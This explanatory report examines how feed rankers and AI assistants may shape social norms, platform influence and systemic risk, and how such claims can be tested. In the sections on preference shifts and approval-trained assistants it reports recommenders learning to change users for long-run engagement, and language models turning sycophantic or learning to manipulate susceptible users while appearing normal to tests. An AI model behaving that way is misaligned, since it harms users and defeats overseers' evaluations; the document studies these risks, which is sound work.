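# How AI Systems May Shape Social Norms, Power and Systemic Risk, and How to Test the Claims

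## What is being claimed and what would count as evidence

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. It determines which posts appear first in a social media feed, which video plays next and which products a shop displays first. An AI assistant is a chatbot or writing tool that runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue and answer text. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) groups the two together because both offer items or solutions in response to a user's preferences or requests. They differ in what an outsider can observe, because a feed mostly selects among things other people made, while an assistant writes the text itself, usually in a private conversation.

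Both can also learn from the people who use them. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which users' choices supply training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. Librarians, friends and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before recommenders did. The paper describes recommenders as different in degree because they are present on every large platform, draw on detailed records of each person, and can change quickly with little human oversight.

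In public debate, people claim that AI systems change social norms, concentrate influence in a few owners, and create systemic risk. The terms "social norms," "influence" and "systemic risk" have narrower meanings than everyday use suggests.

### Norms, influence and systemic risk

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe both that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't (a normative expectation). For example, a tenant who scrubs the bathroom of a shared flat on Sundays follows a norm if she does it because her flatmates take their turns and she believes they think she should take hers. If she would scrub it whatever they did or thought, she has a habit or a personal standard.

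Because the preference is conditional, a norm can collapse without anyone's values changing. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) models an existing norm as a game with two stable outcomes, in which either everyone follows the rule or no one does. People move between them when their beliefs about others change, and those beliefs can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A feed could change such beliefs because it gives each user a sample of what other people do. If the sample contains too many angry posts, users may conclude that anger is common and acceptable.

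A count of behaviour therefore cannot show that a norm has changed; that requires asking people what they believe others do and approve of. *Technohybridism* (2026) applies a similar test to text from language models. A phrase that models frequently produce becomes a norm only when, among other conditions, people correct those who depart from it and come to expect it of one another. The paper uses the wording of scientific abstracts as an example but leaves open whether such a norm has formed. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) claims more broadly that AI may reinforce norms by rewarding some behaviour, weaken others through automated moderation, and introduce new expectations about how to communicate. All three effects are plausible, and each needs to be measured separately.

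Influence is the ability of a system's owner to change what users do or believe by changing the system. It is concentrated when a few owners hold it over many people. A large audience is evidence only of reach, because users might behave the same way under any ranking. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Twitter kept one group of users on a newest-first timeline and gave another a personalised one. Personalisation amplified political messages, and it amplified those of mainstream right-wing parties more than those of their left-wing counterparts. The owner could therefore alter which politicians people saw, but this does not establish that any opinions or votes changed.

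Systemic risk is the risk that a failure or harm spreads through a whole system because its parts depend on one another. The idea comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, cite a standard definition, "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", and contrast it with the breakdown of single parts. They distinguish four levels at which AI could produce it:

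- one model on which many services rely, so that a single bias reaches hiring, lending and content moderation together;
- several models that fail in the same way at the same time;
- a model inside a large platform, whose ranking spreads the model's output;
- a model inside an institution such as a police force or a bank.

European law uses "systemic risk" in two other senses. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines, does not define the term but lists categories of harm, including illegal content, damage to elections and harm to minors. The AI Act limits the term to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues object that older and smaller models can also do widespread damage. A platform's report on "systemic risk" may therefore describe a serious harm that involves no chain of failures.

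### What researchers have measured

Pappalardo and colleagues reviewed 144 articles and sorted the effects into nine outcomes, or thirteen when the three levels of diversity and the three levels of volume are counted separately.

| Outcome | Meaning | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Variety in what a user consumes, in who consumes an item, or in the whole | Individual, item, systemic |
| Volume | Quantity, such as purchases, views or traffic | Individual, item, systemic |
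| Filter bubble | Content conforms to the user's existing preferences or beliefs | Individual |
| Radicalisation | A user or the items shown move towards an extreme | Individual |
| Model collapse | A model degrades over time, as when it trains on its own output | Model |
| Concentration | People or things gather closely, as in traffic jams or shared opinions | Systemic |
| Echo chamber | Surroundings reinforce opinions or choices within a group | Systemic |
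| Inequality | Resources or opportunities fall unevenly within a group | Systemic |
| Polarisation | Users or items separate sharply into groups | Systemic |

The table has no separate row for norms or for the influence of owners. "Concentration" refers to crowding, so a study that finds it has not necessarily found concentrated power. "Systemic" means collective and does not imply that anything will break down. Even familiar labels need checking, because the survey mentions at least twelve definitions of polarisation in the literature.

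### A chain of four links

A claim that a system has changed society has to pass through four links.

1. Objective: what the designers optimise the system for, such as clicks or viewing time.
2. Output: what the system then shows or says.
3. Individual change: how the people exposed to that output come to differ from what they would otherwise have been.
4. Population change: how a community or a country changes, including people who never used the system.

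Evidence for one link does not establish the next. For instance, we can know that a company wants people to keep watching without knowing what its software recommends. One YouTube study in Pappalardo and colleagues' survey used 100,000 artificial accounts and found that YouTube increasingly recommended extremist and conspiratorial channels, especially to accounts with far-right profiles. Another used 360 bots and found that the recommender moved users away from the extremes.

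Inferring effects on people from a system's output is no safer. During the 2020 United States election, Meta and outside researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users saw less uncivil content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. Other feed experiments have had different results.

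An effect can even reverse between individuals and populations. In online retail, the survey reports, recommenders tend to widen the range of products each customer buys while narrowing the range bought by all customers together. Both can happen because many people may discover the same few products. In one traffic simulation of Milan, emissions fell when about half of drivers followed a navigation app's suggestions but rose above the no-app level when nearly all of them did.

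Most experiments do not test this last link. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that a typical trial has one person quit social media while her friends stay on it. Critics worry about mass adoption, which also changes life for teenagers who never open an account. A small effect in such a trial is therefore compatible with a large effect on society, but it is not evidence of one. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, add that experiments rest on assumptions that social media may often violate, especially when the outcome concerns society as a whole.

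### Turning a complaint into a testable claim

No study could confirm or refute the claim "the feed is making people hostile" as it stands. It becomes testable once researchers make six choices.

| Element | What the sentence leaves open | One possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which feed, on which platform | Facebook's main feed |
| Exposure | Which feature of the feed is at fault | Ordering by predicted engagement |
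| Outcome | What counts as hostility | Rating of the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) |
| Comparison | More hostile than under what alternative | The same feed with the newest posts first |
| Population | Which people | Adults in the United States who use Facebook weekly |
| Period | How long the effect takes | Three months |

The claim is then that, among US adults who use Facebook weekly, three months on the engagement-ranked feed lowers their ratings of the opposing party's supporters, compared with three months on a newest-first feed.

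The choice of outcome matters most. Hostility could mean the angry posts people see, the insults they write, the dislike they feel or their belief that insults are normal. The Meta experiment found an effect on the number of uncivil posts people saw but not on polarisation. A careful person making the claim also says beforehand how large a difference would matter. Even then, the rewritten claim concerns only the third link. A claim about the country would need a comparison between whole communities, or some other evidence about people outside the experiment.

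### Reading the results

An audit is a systematic test of what a system shows or says. Researchers often use "sock puppets", artificial accounts that follow a script and record what they receive. Audits provide evidence about the system's output, but no direct evidence about people.

A randomised experiment assigns people to different versions of a system by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the version they use. Suppose 1,400 people use the ranked feed, 1,400 use the newest-first feed, and the first group's ratings end up 2 points lower. Four more terms help in judging such a result.

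The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If it is 20 points here, the difference is 0.1 standard deviations. Expressing the difference this way allows rough comparison with studies that use other scales.

If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In this invented case, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. With only 140 people in each group, it would run from about −3 to 7 points, and the study could not distinguish a sizeable effect from none. An interval that includes zero is weak evidence of no effect unless it is also narrow.

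The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between the randomly assigned groups, including participants who didn't comply. This keeps the comparison fair when some participants return to their old feed, but it usually understates the effect on those who complied.

Spillover is an effect on people who did not receive the treatment. A participant with a newest-first feed still reads and answers friends whose feeds are ranked. If ranking has made those friends angrier, some of their anger reaches participants with either type of feed, and comparing the two groups does not measure it.

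### Who assesses, and with what access

Platforms have the fullest access and routinely run experiments on their own ranking, largely to raise engagement, but outsiders seldom see the results. The European Union requires the largest services to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as long, legalistic and hard to understand, and present a searchable library of them.

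Regulators can demand information that platforms do not volunteer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission may request information from services that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month, and may open investigations into them. It added ChatGPT to its list of these services in August 2026, as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) explains that the Commission chose this category because ChatGPT now includes search functions and the DSA has no category for very large AI platforms.

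*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes two legal routes for outside researchers to get platform data in the EU. Since 2023 they have been able to ask platforms for public data, and since October 2025 they have been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data. In practice, access has lagged behind the law. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X accepted 4.7% of researchers' requests, and that one research group obtained access only through a Berlin court. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access to public data. That month, *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) noted that a tracker of applications to X listed no grants of direct access.

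Researchers without a platform's cooperation can use sock puppets (fake accounts that imitate users), ask volunteers to install a browser add-on that records their feeds, or build their own version of the platform. One team whose work is covered in Pappalardo and colleagues' survey built an imitation of YouTube and tested 7,851 people on it. These methods can test the second link fairly well, but the third is harder to test.

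The gap is wider for AI assistants. Developers hold the conversations, and in 2024 Pappalardo and colleagues found that outside researchers could not obtain users' prompts and the replies to them. Every generative AI study in their survey was a simulation. Developers assess their own models, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI directs them to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation is closely related to norms. ChatGPT's new status should in principle allow researchers to request its data. But its conversations are private, so the route for public data will probably yield little, and researchers will have to apply through national regulators for most of what matters.

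## Finding out what the system is optimised for

The first of the four links is the objective. For most social media feeds, this is predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time that the software predicts a post will get. Engineers have to write the objective as a formula, so outsiders can sometimes learn exactly what it is. X, formerly Twitter, has published its formula, and leaked documents revealed part of Facebook's. Most other companies describe theirs only in general terms.

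### From candidates to a ranked feed

Engagement ranking follows much the same steps on every large platform. X (2026) described its version in the notes to a May 2026 code release.

1. Gather candidates. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before.
2. Predict. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post. X's notes list 15 actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author.
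3. Multiply and add. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that engineers have chosen for that action, and adds up the results.
4. Sort. The posts with the highest totals go to the top, after filters have removed spam and other unwanted material.
5. Retrain. The user's responses become new data from which the model learns its next predictions.

The third step is the core of the objective:

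score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Σ means "add up over all the actions". Actions the company welcomes have positive weights, and actions such as reporting a post have negative ones.

In 2023 Twitter published a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) confirms. Suppose that Post A is a photograph of a neighbour's garden and Post B is a scornful remark about people who keep dogs in flats. The model gives a certain user a 10% chance of liking Post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For Post B the chances are 3% and 2%. With all other actions left out, the scores are:

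- Post A: (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.002) = 0.077
- Post B: (0.5 × 0.03) + (13.5 × 0.02) = 0.285

Post B ranks higher because people argue with it, even though the user is less than a third as likely to like it. The formula has one term for all replies, so an insult raises it as much as a congratulation does.

These weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do and do not count what other people have already done. People often misread them as exchange rates, as though one reply equalled or cancelled 27 likes. The weights also compensate for how rare an action is. If a like has a weight of 0.5, a one in ten chance that a user will like a post adds 0.05 to the post's score. An action with a one in a thousand chance would need a weight of 50 to add as much. An assessor therefore needs to know the typical size of the prediction, as well as the weight, to tell whether an action dominates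 the feed.

Retraining makes the objective harder to study because the software mostly learns from responses to posts it selected. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in a simulation of predictive policing. Officers went to the districts with the highest predicted crime and found more crime there because they were present, and the resulting data led to their being sent back. Over time, the simulated distribution of crime became unrealistic. Feeds could entrench an early guess about a user in the same way, but outsiders can't easily check because platforms don't reveal how often they retrain.

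### What X has published

The 2023 weights are now history, and X's successive releases are a good lesson in what published code does and doesn't establish.

| Release | What it disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Most of the ranking code and, in a separate file, the weights | Trained models, user data and most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts |
| January 2026, updated in May | The design of a new prediction model and, in May, a small trained version | The weights |
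| August 2026 | Working weights, filters and adjustments to the score | User data and any independent check that X's servers run the same code |

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the first release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* (2023). He pointed out that the code left out the most informative item, the weights, which Twitter adjusted often and stored separately. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found the same gap in a later version of that repository, where all 30 weight parameters default to zero, so the code as published would give every post a score of zero.

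Even the published file showed the weights at only one point in time. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes an early reading in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet. Twitter soon revised the file, and the new version gave replies half that weight.

The first 2026 release drew a harsher response. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026) reports that X answered part of that criticism on 13 August 2026 by adding the weights its system actually uses. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*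 relays a TechCrunch report that this release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. X also began letting frequent posters download a file showing whether its systems had labelled their account or posts.

The August weights keep a like at 0.5 but cut a reply to 5. Copying a post's link, which did not feature in the 2023 discussion, has a weight of about 20. Social Media Today reports the same figures for links and replies, citing Business Insider's reading of the code. The most detailed public account, a blog post called *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives reporting a post a weight of −234. The post is based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, so its finer points are worth checking in the repository.

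With the new weights, Post A scores 0.060 and Post B scores 0.115, so Post B still ranks higher, but by much less. If the model also predicted a 3 in 10,000 chance that Post B would be reported, the penalty would be 0.07 and Post B would fall below Post A. A small change in the predicted chance of a rare event can therefore reverse the ranking produced by the like and reply weights.

The lower reply weight of 5 does not apply to every post. X raises it to 20 for original posts by accounts that the user follows and that follow the user back. X appears to have set the weights this way because of angry replies. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) describes a study that linked the feed's pursuit of engagement to ragebait. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that the company had already changed the system. He wrote that the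 reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait and that angry replies had led people to see more of it (quoted in Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). He called the remedy a "15x boost" for friends' posts, but the code adds 15 to the weight of 5, a fourfold increase.

Bier's statement is useful evidence because he is an insider conceding that the mechanism in the worked example operated on a real platform. He also says that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude, but his word is the only evidence for this.

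The sum is also not the final score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X makes several adjustments afterwards:

- it multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625, and reduces later ones further;
- it multiplies posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, along with replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow;
- it can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth place;
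- it penalises posts that closely resemble others in the feed.

X wrote in its notes from May that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature. This claim is about how the model makes predictions. People at the company still choose the weights and these adjustments, and their choices reflect what they want the feed to do.

Such choices change over time, as with "dwell", the time a user pauses over a post. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed its apparent absence because people stare at things they would never endorse. The August 2026 weights include 0.004 for each predicted second of dwell. If the model outputs plain seconds, a predicted ten-second pause adds 0.04, nearly as much as the like term adds for Post A.

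None of this shows how many people a particular post will reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. A higher score changes who sees a post, and their responses change later predictions. The final effect on the audience could therefore be smaller or larger than the multiplier, and only the company could measure it, by running an experiment.

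### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company changing its objective and then studying the result. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the main feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and news. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and to find that time more valuable.

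In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal later described the scoring behind the slogan, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on how closely the two people were connected.

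Counting comments is a reasonable but imperfect way to measure meaningful exchange, because strangers quarrelling under a news story also leave many long comments. Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were adapting their posts to the new ranking. One Polish party told them the ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. According to other memos, misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.

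Staff proposed remedies, including removing a term that favoured posts likely to be reshared down a long chain. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg accepted this for some political and health content but resisted extending it to other content if that would noticeably reduce the interactions the company counted. If the report is right, "meaningful social interactions" had become a target that Facebook could put ahead of the purpose it was meant to serve. Facebook replied that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which in many countries had been growing before the platform existed.

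Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post used another set of the documents for *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021), which reported that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its data scientists found in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. After the company cut the angry face's weight to zero in 2020, its researchers found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and that their overall activity did not fall.

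These documents are strong evidence about the objective, fairly good evidence about the feed's output, and weaker evidence about what happened to the public. The party's statement is testimony from people with an interest in explaining their own conduct, and Haugen chose which documents to copy. Nothing in them compares citizens who had the new ranking with similar citizens who did not.

### When changing the user pays

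The objective discussed so far covers one viewing at a time, so the software looks for what users, as they are now, will respond to. If designers instead reward it for engagement over weeks or months, it can also score well by changing people so that they respond more.

Suppose a user sees ten posts a day for ten days. She clicks on three out of ten gardening posts, however many she has seen. She clicks on two out of ten crime stories at first, but they make her anxious, and after each day of crime stories she clicks on one more out of ten, up to five.

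| Policy | Clicks on days 1 to 4 | Clicks on days 5 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening every day | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 a day | 30 |
| Crime every day | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 a day | 44 |

A system that maximises today's clicks picks gardening on the first day and keeps picking it, while one that maximises the ten-day total picks crime because that total is higher for crime. The second system can cause anxiety without having any concept of it or any intention to cause it.

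*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives this effect its name. Distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives after training. It is "auto-induced" when the system's own outputs cause it, as when recommendations alter who uses a service and what those people like. The paper shows that the incentive to cause such a shift can be hidden. A model trained only to predict the next click may ignore its effect on later users. But if engineers add an outer process that repeatedly keeps the versions that perform best over time, the surviving versions can be those that changed their users.

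The paper tests this with a simple game, in which a learner can give up some reward now to improve its situation later, and with a simulated recommender. Some learners that were supposed to be short-sighted pursued the later gain. The paper's remedy is to move learners between groups of users, so that a learner that changes one group does not benefit from the change. The result matters for ordinary business practice because a company that runs two rankings for a month and keeps whichever retains more users has an outer process of this kind, even if the model inside each ranking optimises only for the next click.

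Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to measure and restrain the effect in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They first train a model of how users' preferences move in response to what they see. They use it to estimate where a proposed recommender would take people, and compare that with a "safe" path, such as how preferences would have developed without the recommender. Then they subtract a penalty for the gap. In outline:

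value = predicted engagement over time − penalty × distance from the safe path

In the invented example, the crime policy gains 14 clicks, so any penalty of more than 14 clicks makes the system go back to recommending gardening. In the paper's simulations, recommenders with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

The safe path is hard to define because choosing a baseline means deciding which changes in preferences count as harm, and data cannot settle that. Someone who discovers jazz through a music service has changed preferences too, and may be grateful. Theoretical work also differs on what makes the problem worse. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which accuracy itself is the danger, whatever the time horizon. In that model, a perfectly accurate recommender quickly caused users' interests to degenerate, while some randomness in their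 choices slowed the process.

All of this work is theory or simulation, and the researchers wrote or estimated the simulated users' responses. It shows that the incentive exists under stated conditions. Rewards over longer periods are in use. In 2019, Google researchers described a recommender trained this way and tested on YouTube. Whether any commercial system has learned to shift its users' preferences for gain is unknown. An assessor who learns that a recommender is rewarded over weeks has a reason to test for changes in users, but has not yet shown that any occurred.

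### Assistants trained on approval

AI assistants are trained on an objective with a similar form. After a language model has learned to continue text, developers train it further by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score usually combines several signals, including people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers choose the weight of each signal, much as X chooses the weight of a reply.

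People's approval is an imperfect guide to a good answer for the same reason that replies are an imperfect guide to a good post. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It found that people comparing answers tended to prefer ones that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one.

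A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users posted conversations in which the model praised poor ideas and endorsed reckless decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

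Before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like an assistant cannot detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic assistant can win users' approval by flattering them.

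The explanation is OpenAI's own, and no outsider has been able to rerun the training without the thumbs-up signal. A simulation supports the mechanism. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to give manipulative answers. When only about 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to target those users and behave normally with the rest, which tests on average users would miss. Neither case measures how flattery affects real people, which requires separate experiments.

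### What to request and what to infer

For most systems an assessor begins with neither a code release nor a leak. Narayanan argues that code is seldom the thing to ask for, because most engagement-ranking systems follow a known template. How a company has configured its system matters more, and the company can disclose that without exposing anyone's private data. A useful request covers:

- every action the system predicts, with its exact definition, since a "click" might mean opening a post or reading it for two minutes;
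- the weights, with the date of each change and the reason for it;
- adjustments made after the sum, including exceptions for named accounts;
- the measure by which managers decide whether to keep a change, and the period over which they apply it;
- the results of experiments in which the company varied the weights.

The fourth item is the easiest to forget. If managers adjust the weights until more people return each week, weekly return is the real objective and the published weights are a means to it. The equivalent request for an assistant would cover the reward signals, their relative weights and the tests that can block a release. An assistant's published principles describe how the developer intends it to behave, but not how training scores its answers.

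The Digital Services Act helps with some of this in Europe. It requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, and it lets regulators demand information about how the largest platforms design and test those systems. The regulators' power is more useful, because the public statements tend to be general.

When a company refuses to disclose what its system is optimised for, an assessor can try to infer it from the system's behaviour. One method uses two sock-puppet accounts that follow the same people and differ only in that one pauses over angry posts while the other scrolls past them. If their feeds diverge, the system uses viewing time. The company's statements to investors and advice to advertisers also help, because it has reason to be candid there about which metrics it pursues.

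Observed rankings can rule out some objectives and make others likely, but they can't reveal a unique formula. In the worked example, someone who sees Post B above Post A and knows all four probabilities can conclude only that a reply weighs more than about 3.9 times as much as a like. Both 13.5 and 5 satisfy that. In practice the probabilities are hidden too, and a high weight with a low predicted probability can give the same score as a low weight with a high one.

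### Does engagement show what people want?

A serious argument for engagement ranking is that people's clicks may show what they want more accurately than their survey answers do. A chronological feed can also bury a post about a sister's wedding under forty posts from a news outlet. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) criticises engagement ranking but cites several studies in which it kept more users than chronological feeds did. People who return to a feed are probably getting something they want from it.

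Treating every action as a sign of approval is a mistake, because people reply to posts they despise and slow down to look at accidents. They may also act on impulse and regret it, so someone who finishes a bowl of crisps may not want it refilled. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a formal model in which a platform can raise engagement while making users worse off by their own considered judgement.

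Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference directly. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, they reordered people's own X feeds according to values the participants had said they cared about, such as caring or independent thought. Across 188 reordered feeds, the average correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This shows that a post's position in a feed ordered by engagement is a poor guide to whether it expresses the user's values. It does not show that engagement ranking works against those values, because a random shuffle would also score about 0. The experiments also did not establish that people would keep using the reordered feed.

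Experiments can measure how much a platform would lose by giving less weight to impulsive or hostile reactions, and the early results are encouraging. Activity on Facebook held up when its ranking stopped counting angry reactions, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite a study that moved anti-democratic posts down people's feeds without a measurable fall in engagement. Both changes were narrow. A company that claims its users want what the feed gives them can test the claim by asking a random sample of users, soon after they see a post, whether they were glad to have seen it, and comparing their answers with the post's ranking score.

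## Measuring what the system amplifies

A ranking formula only partly determines what people see. X now gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, but how many angry posts a user sees also depends on what the people she follows write and how she responds. To study the system's output, researchers record what a feed shows and compare it with what a different feed would have shown.

Amplification is how much more often a system shows a kind of content than a stated baseline would. It can be a ratio or a difference:

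relative amplification = (share of the ranked feed ÷ share of the baseline feed) − 1

difference = share of the ranked feed − share of the baseline feed

Suppose hostile posts fill 10% of the baseline feed and 13% of the ranked feed. The ranking amplifies them by 30%, or by 3 percentage points. Someone who reads 100 posts a day sees three more hostile ones. The two measures give very different impressions when the content is rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is an amplification of 200%, but the same reader sees only one extra such post every five days. Anyone reporting amplification should therefore give the content's share of both the baseline feed and the ranked feed.

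### How the baseline changes the answer

In this invented example, the ranked feed is the same in every row and contains 13% hostile posts.

| Baseline | Hostile posts in the baseline | Relative amplification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest posts from followed accounts | 10% | +30% | +3 points |
| One random recent post from each followed account | 6.5% | +100% | +6.5 points |
| The platform's previous ranking | 20% | −35% | −7 points |

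A company could say that its new ranking cut hostile posts by a third, while a critic says that the same ranking doubled them, and both could be right because they are making different comparisons. The company is measuring whether the feed has improved, and the critic is measuring whether the ranking favours hostile posts over other posts by the same accounts.

Most researchers compare ranked feeds with a chronological feed because several platforms offer one, so users could actually have it. But a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected both kinds of feed from American Twitter users and found that the ranking reduced the visibility of news outlets more than that of any other accounts, which they think is probably because outlets post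 so frequently. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data and listed the ten accounts that reached the most participants in each kind of feed. Six were news organisations in the chronological feeds, and none were in the ranked feeds. Twitter's ranking reduced the reach of news compared with a chronological feed, but it might not have done so compared with a feed that allowed each account one post.

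The result can also depend on which ranker is used for comparison. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reordered people's X feeds by the values those people had chosen, posts expressing each of the measured values became more prominent. Compared with those reordered feeds, X's ranking plays down all the values, including caring and tradition. A later study compared X's ranking with a chronological feed and found that it amplifies tradition and plays down caring.

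Ranking algorithms also influence what appears in a chronological feed. People discover accounts to follow through the ranked feed, and authors learn to write posts that rank well. Milli and colleagues point out that the long-term effect of ranking could therefore be larger than the difference between the two feeds on any one day.

### Five ways to collect the data

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
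|---|---|---|
| Paired feeds | Software records the ranked and chronological feeds of the same real user at the same time | Long-term effects, and people who will not install the software |
| Scripted accounts | Sock puppets follow chosen accounts and record what the platform shows them | The way real people's behaviour shapes their feeds |
| Counterfactual bots | Bots copy a real person's history, then either repeat that person's later choices or follow recommendations | The way people choose among recommendations |
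| Donated data | Volunteers hand over records of what they saw | What another ranking would have shown them |
| Platform holdout | The company keeps a random group of users on a simpler feed | The effect of ranking on what everyone else writes |

Scripted accounts are cheap to run and give the researcher full control. One team that Efstratiou and colleagues cite ran 120 of them on X during the 2024 United States election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from recommendations to people who did not follow them. But because no person chose what to read, such a test cannot separate the platform's contribution from what real users would have sought out.

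A platform holdout gives the strongest comparison because the company assigns feeds at random and can include every kind of user and device, but outsiders cannot repeat it. Donated data show what volunteers saw over weeks or months, but they are evidence of amplification only if researchers can reconstruct a baseline, for instance from all posts by the accounts each volunteer follows.

### Political slant on Twitter and YouTube

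The Twitter holdout mentioned in the opening section, reported by Huszár and colleagues in 2022, is the largest published audit of a feed. The chronological group contained about two million randomly chosen users, and the advantage for right-leaning politicians appeared in six of the seven countries studied. The ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources but, as Efstratiou and colleagues note, the experiment showed no such advantage for extreme political groups. The experiment ended before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and the company has since replaced the ranking, so the result describes a past system.

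The holdout could not show why the right gained. Efstratiou and colleagues looked for an explanation in feeds from February 2023. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and classified each account by which side followed it. The ranking increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning or neutral accounts, whether the participant was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The gain disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it.

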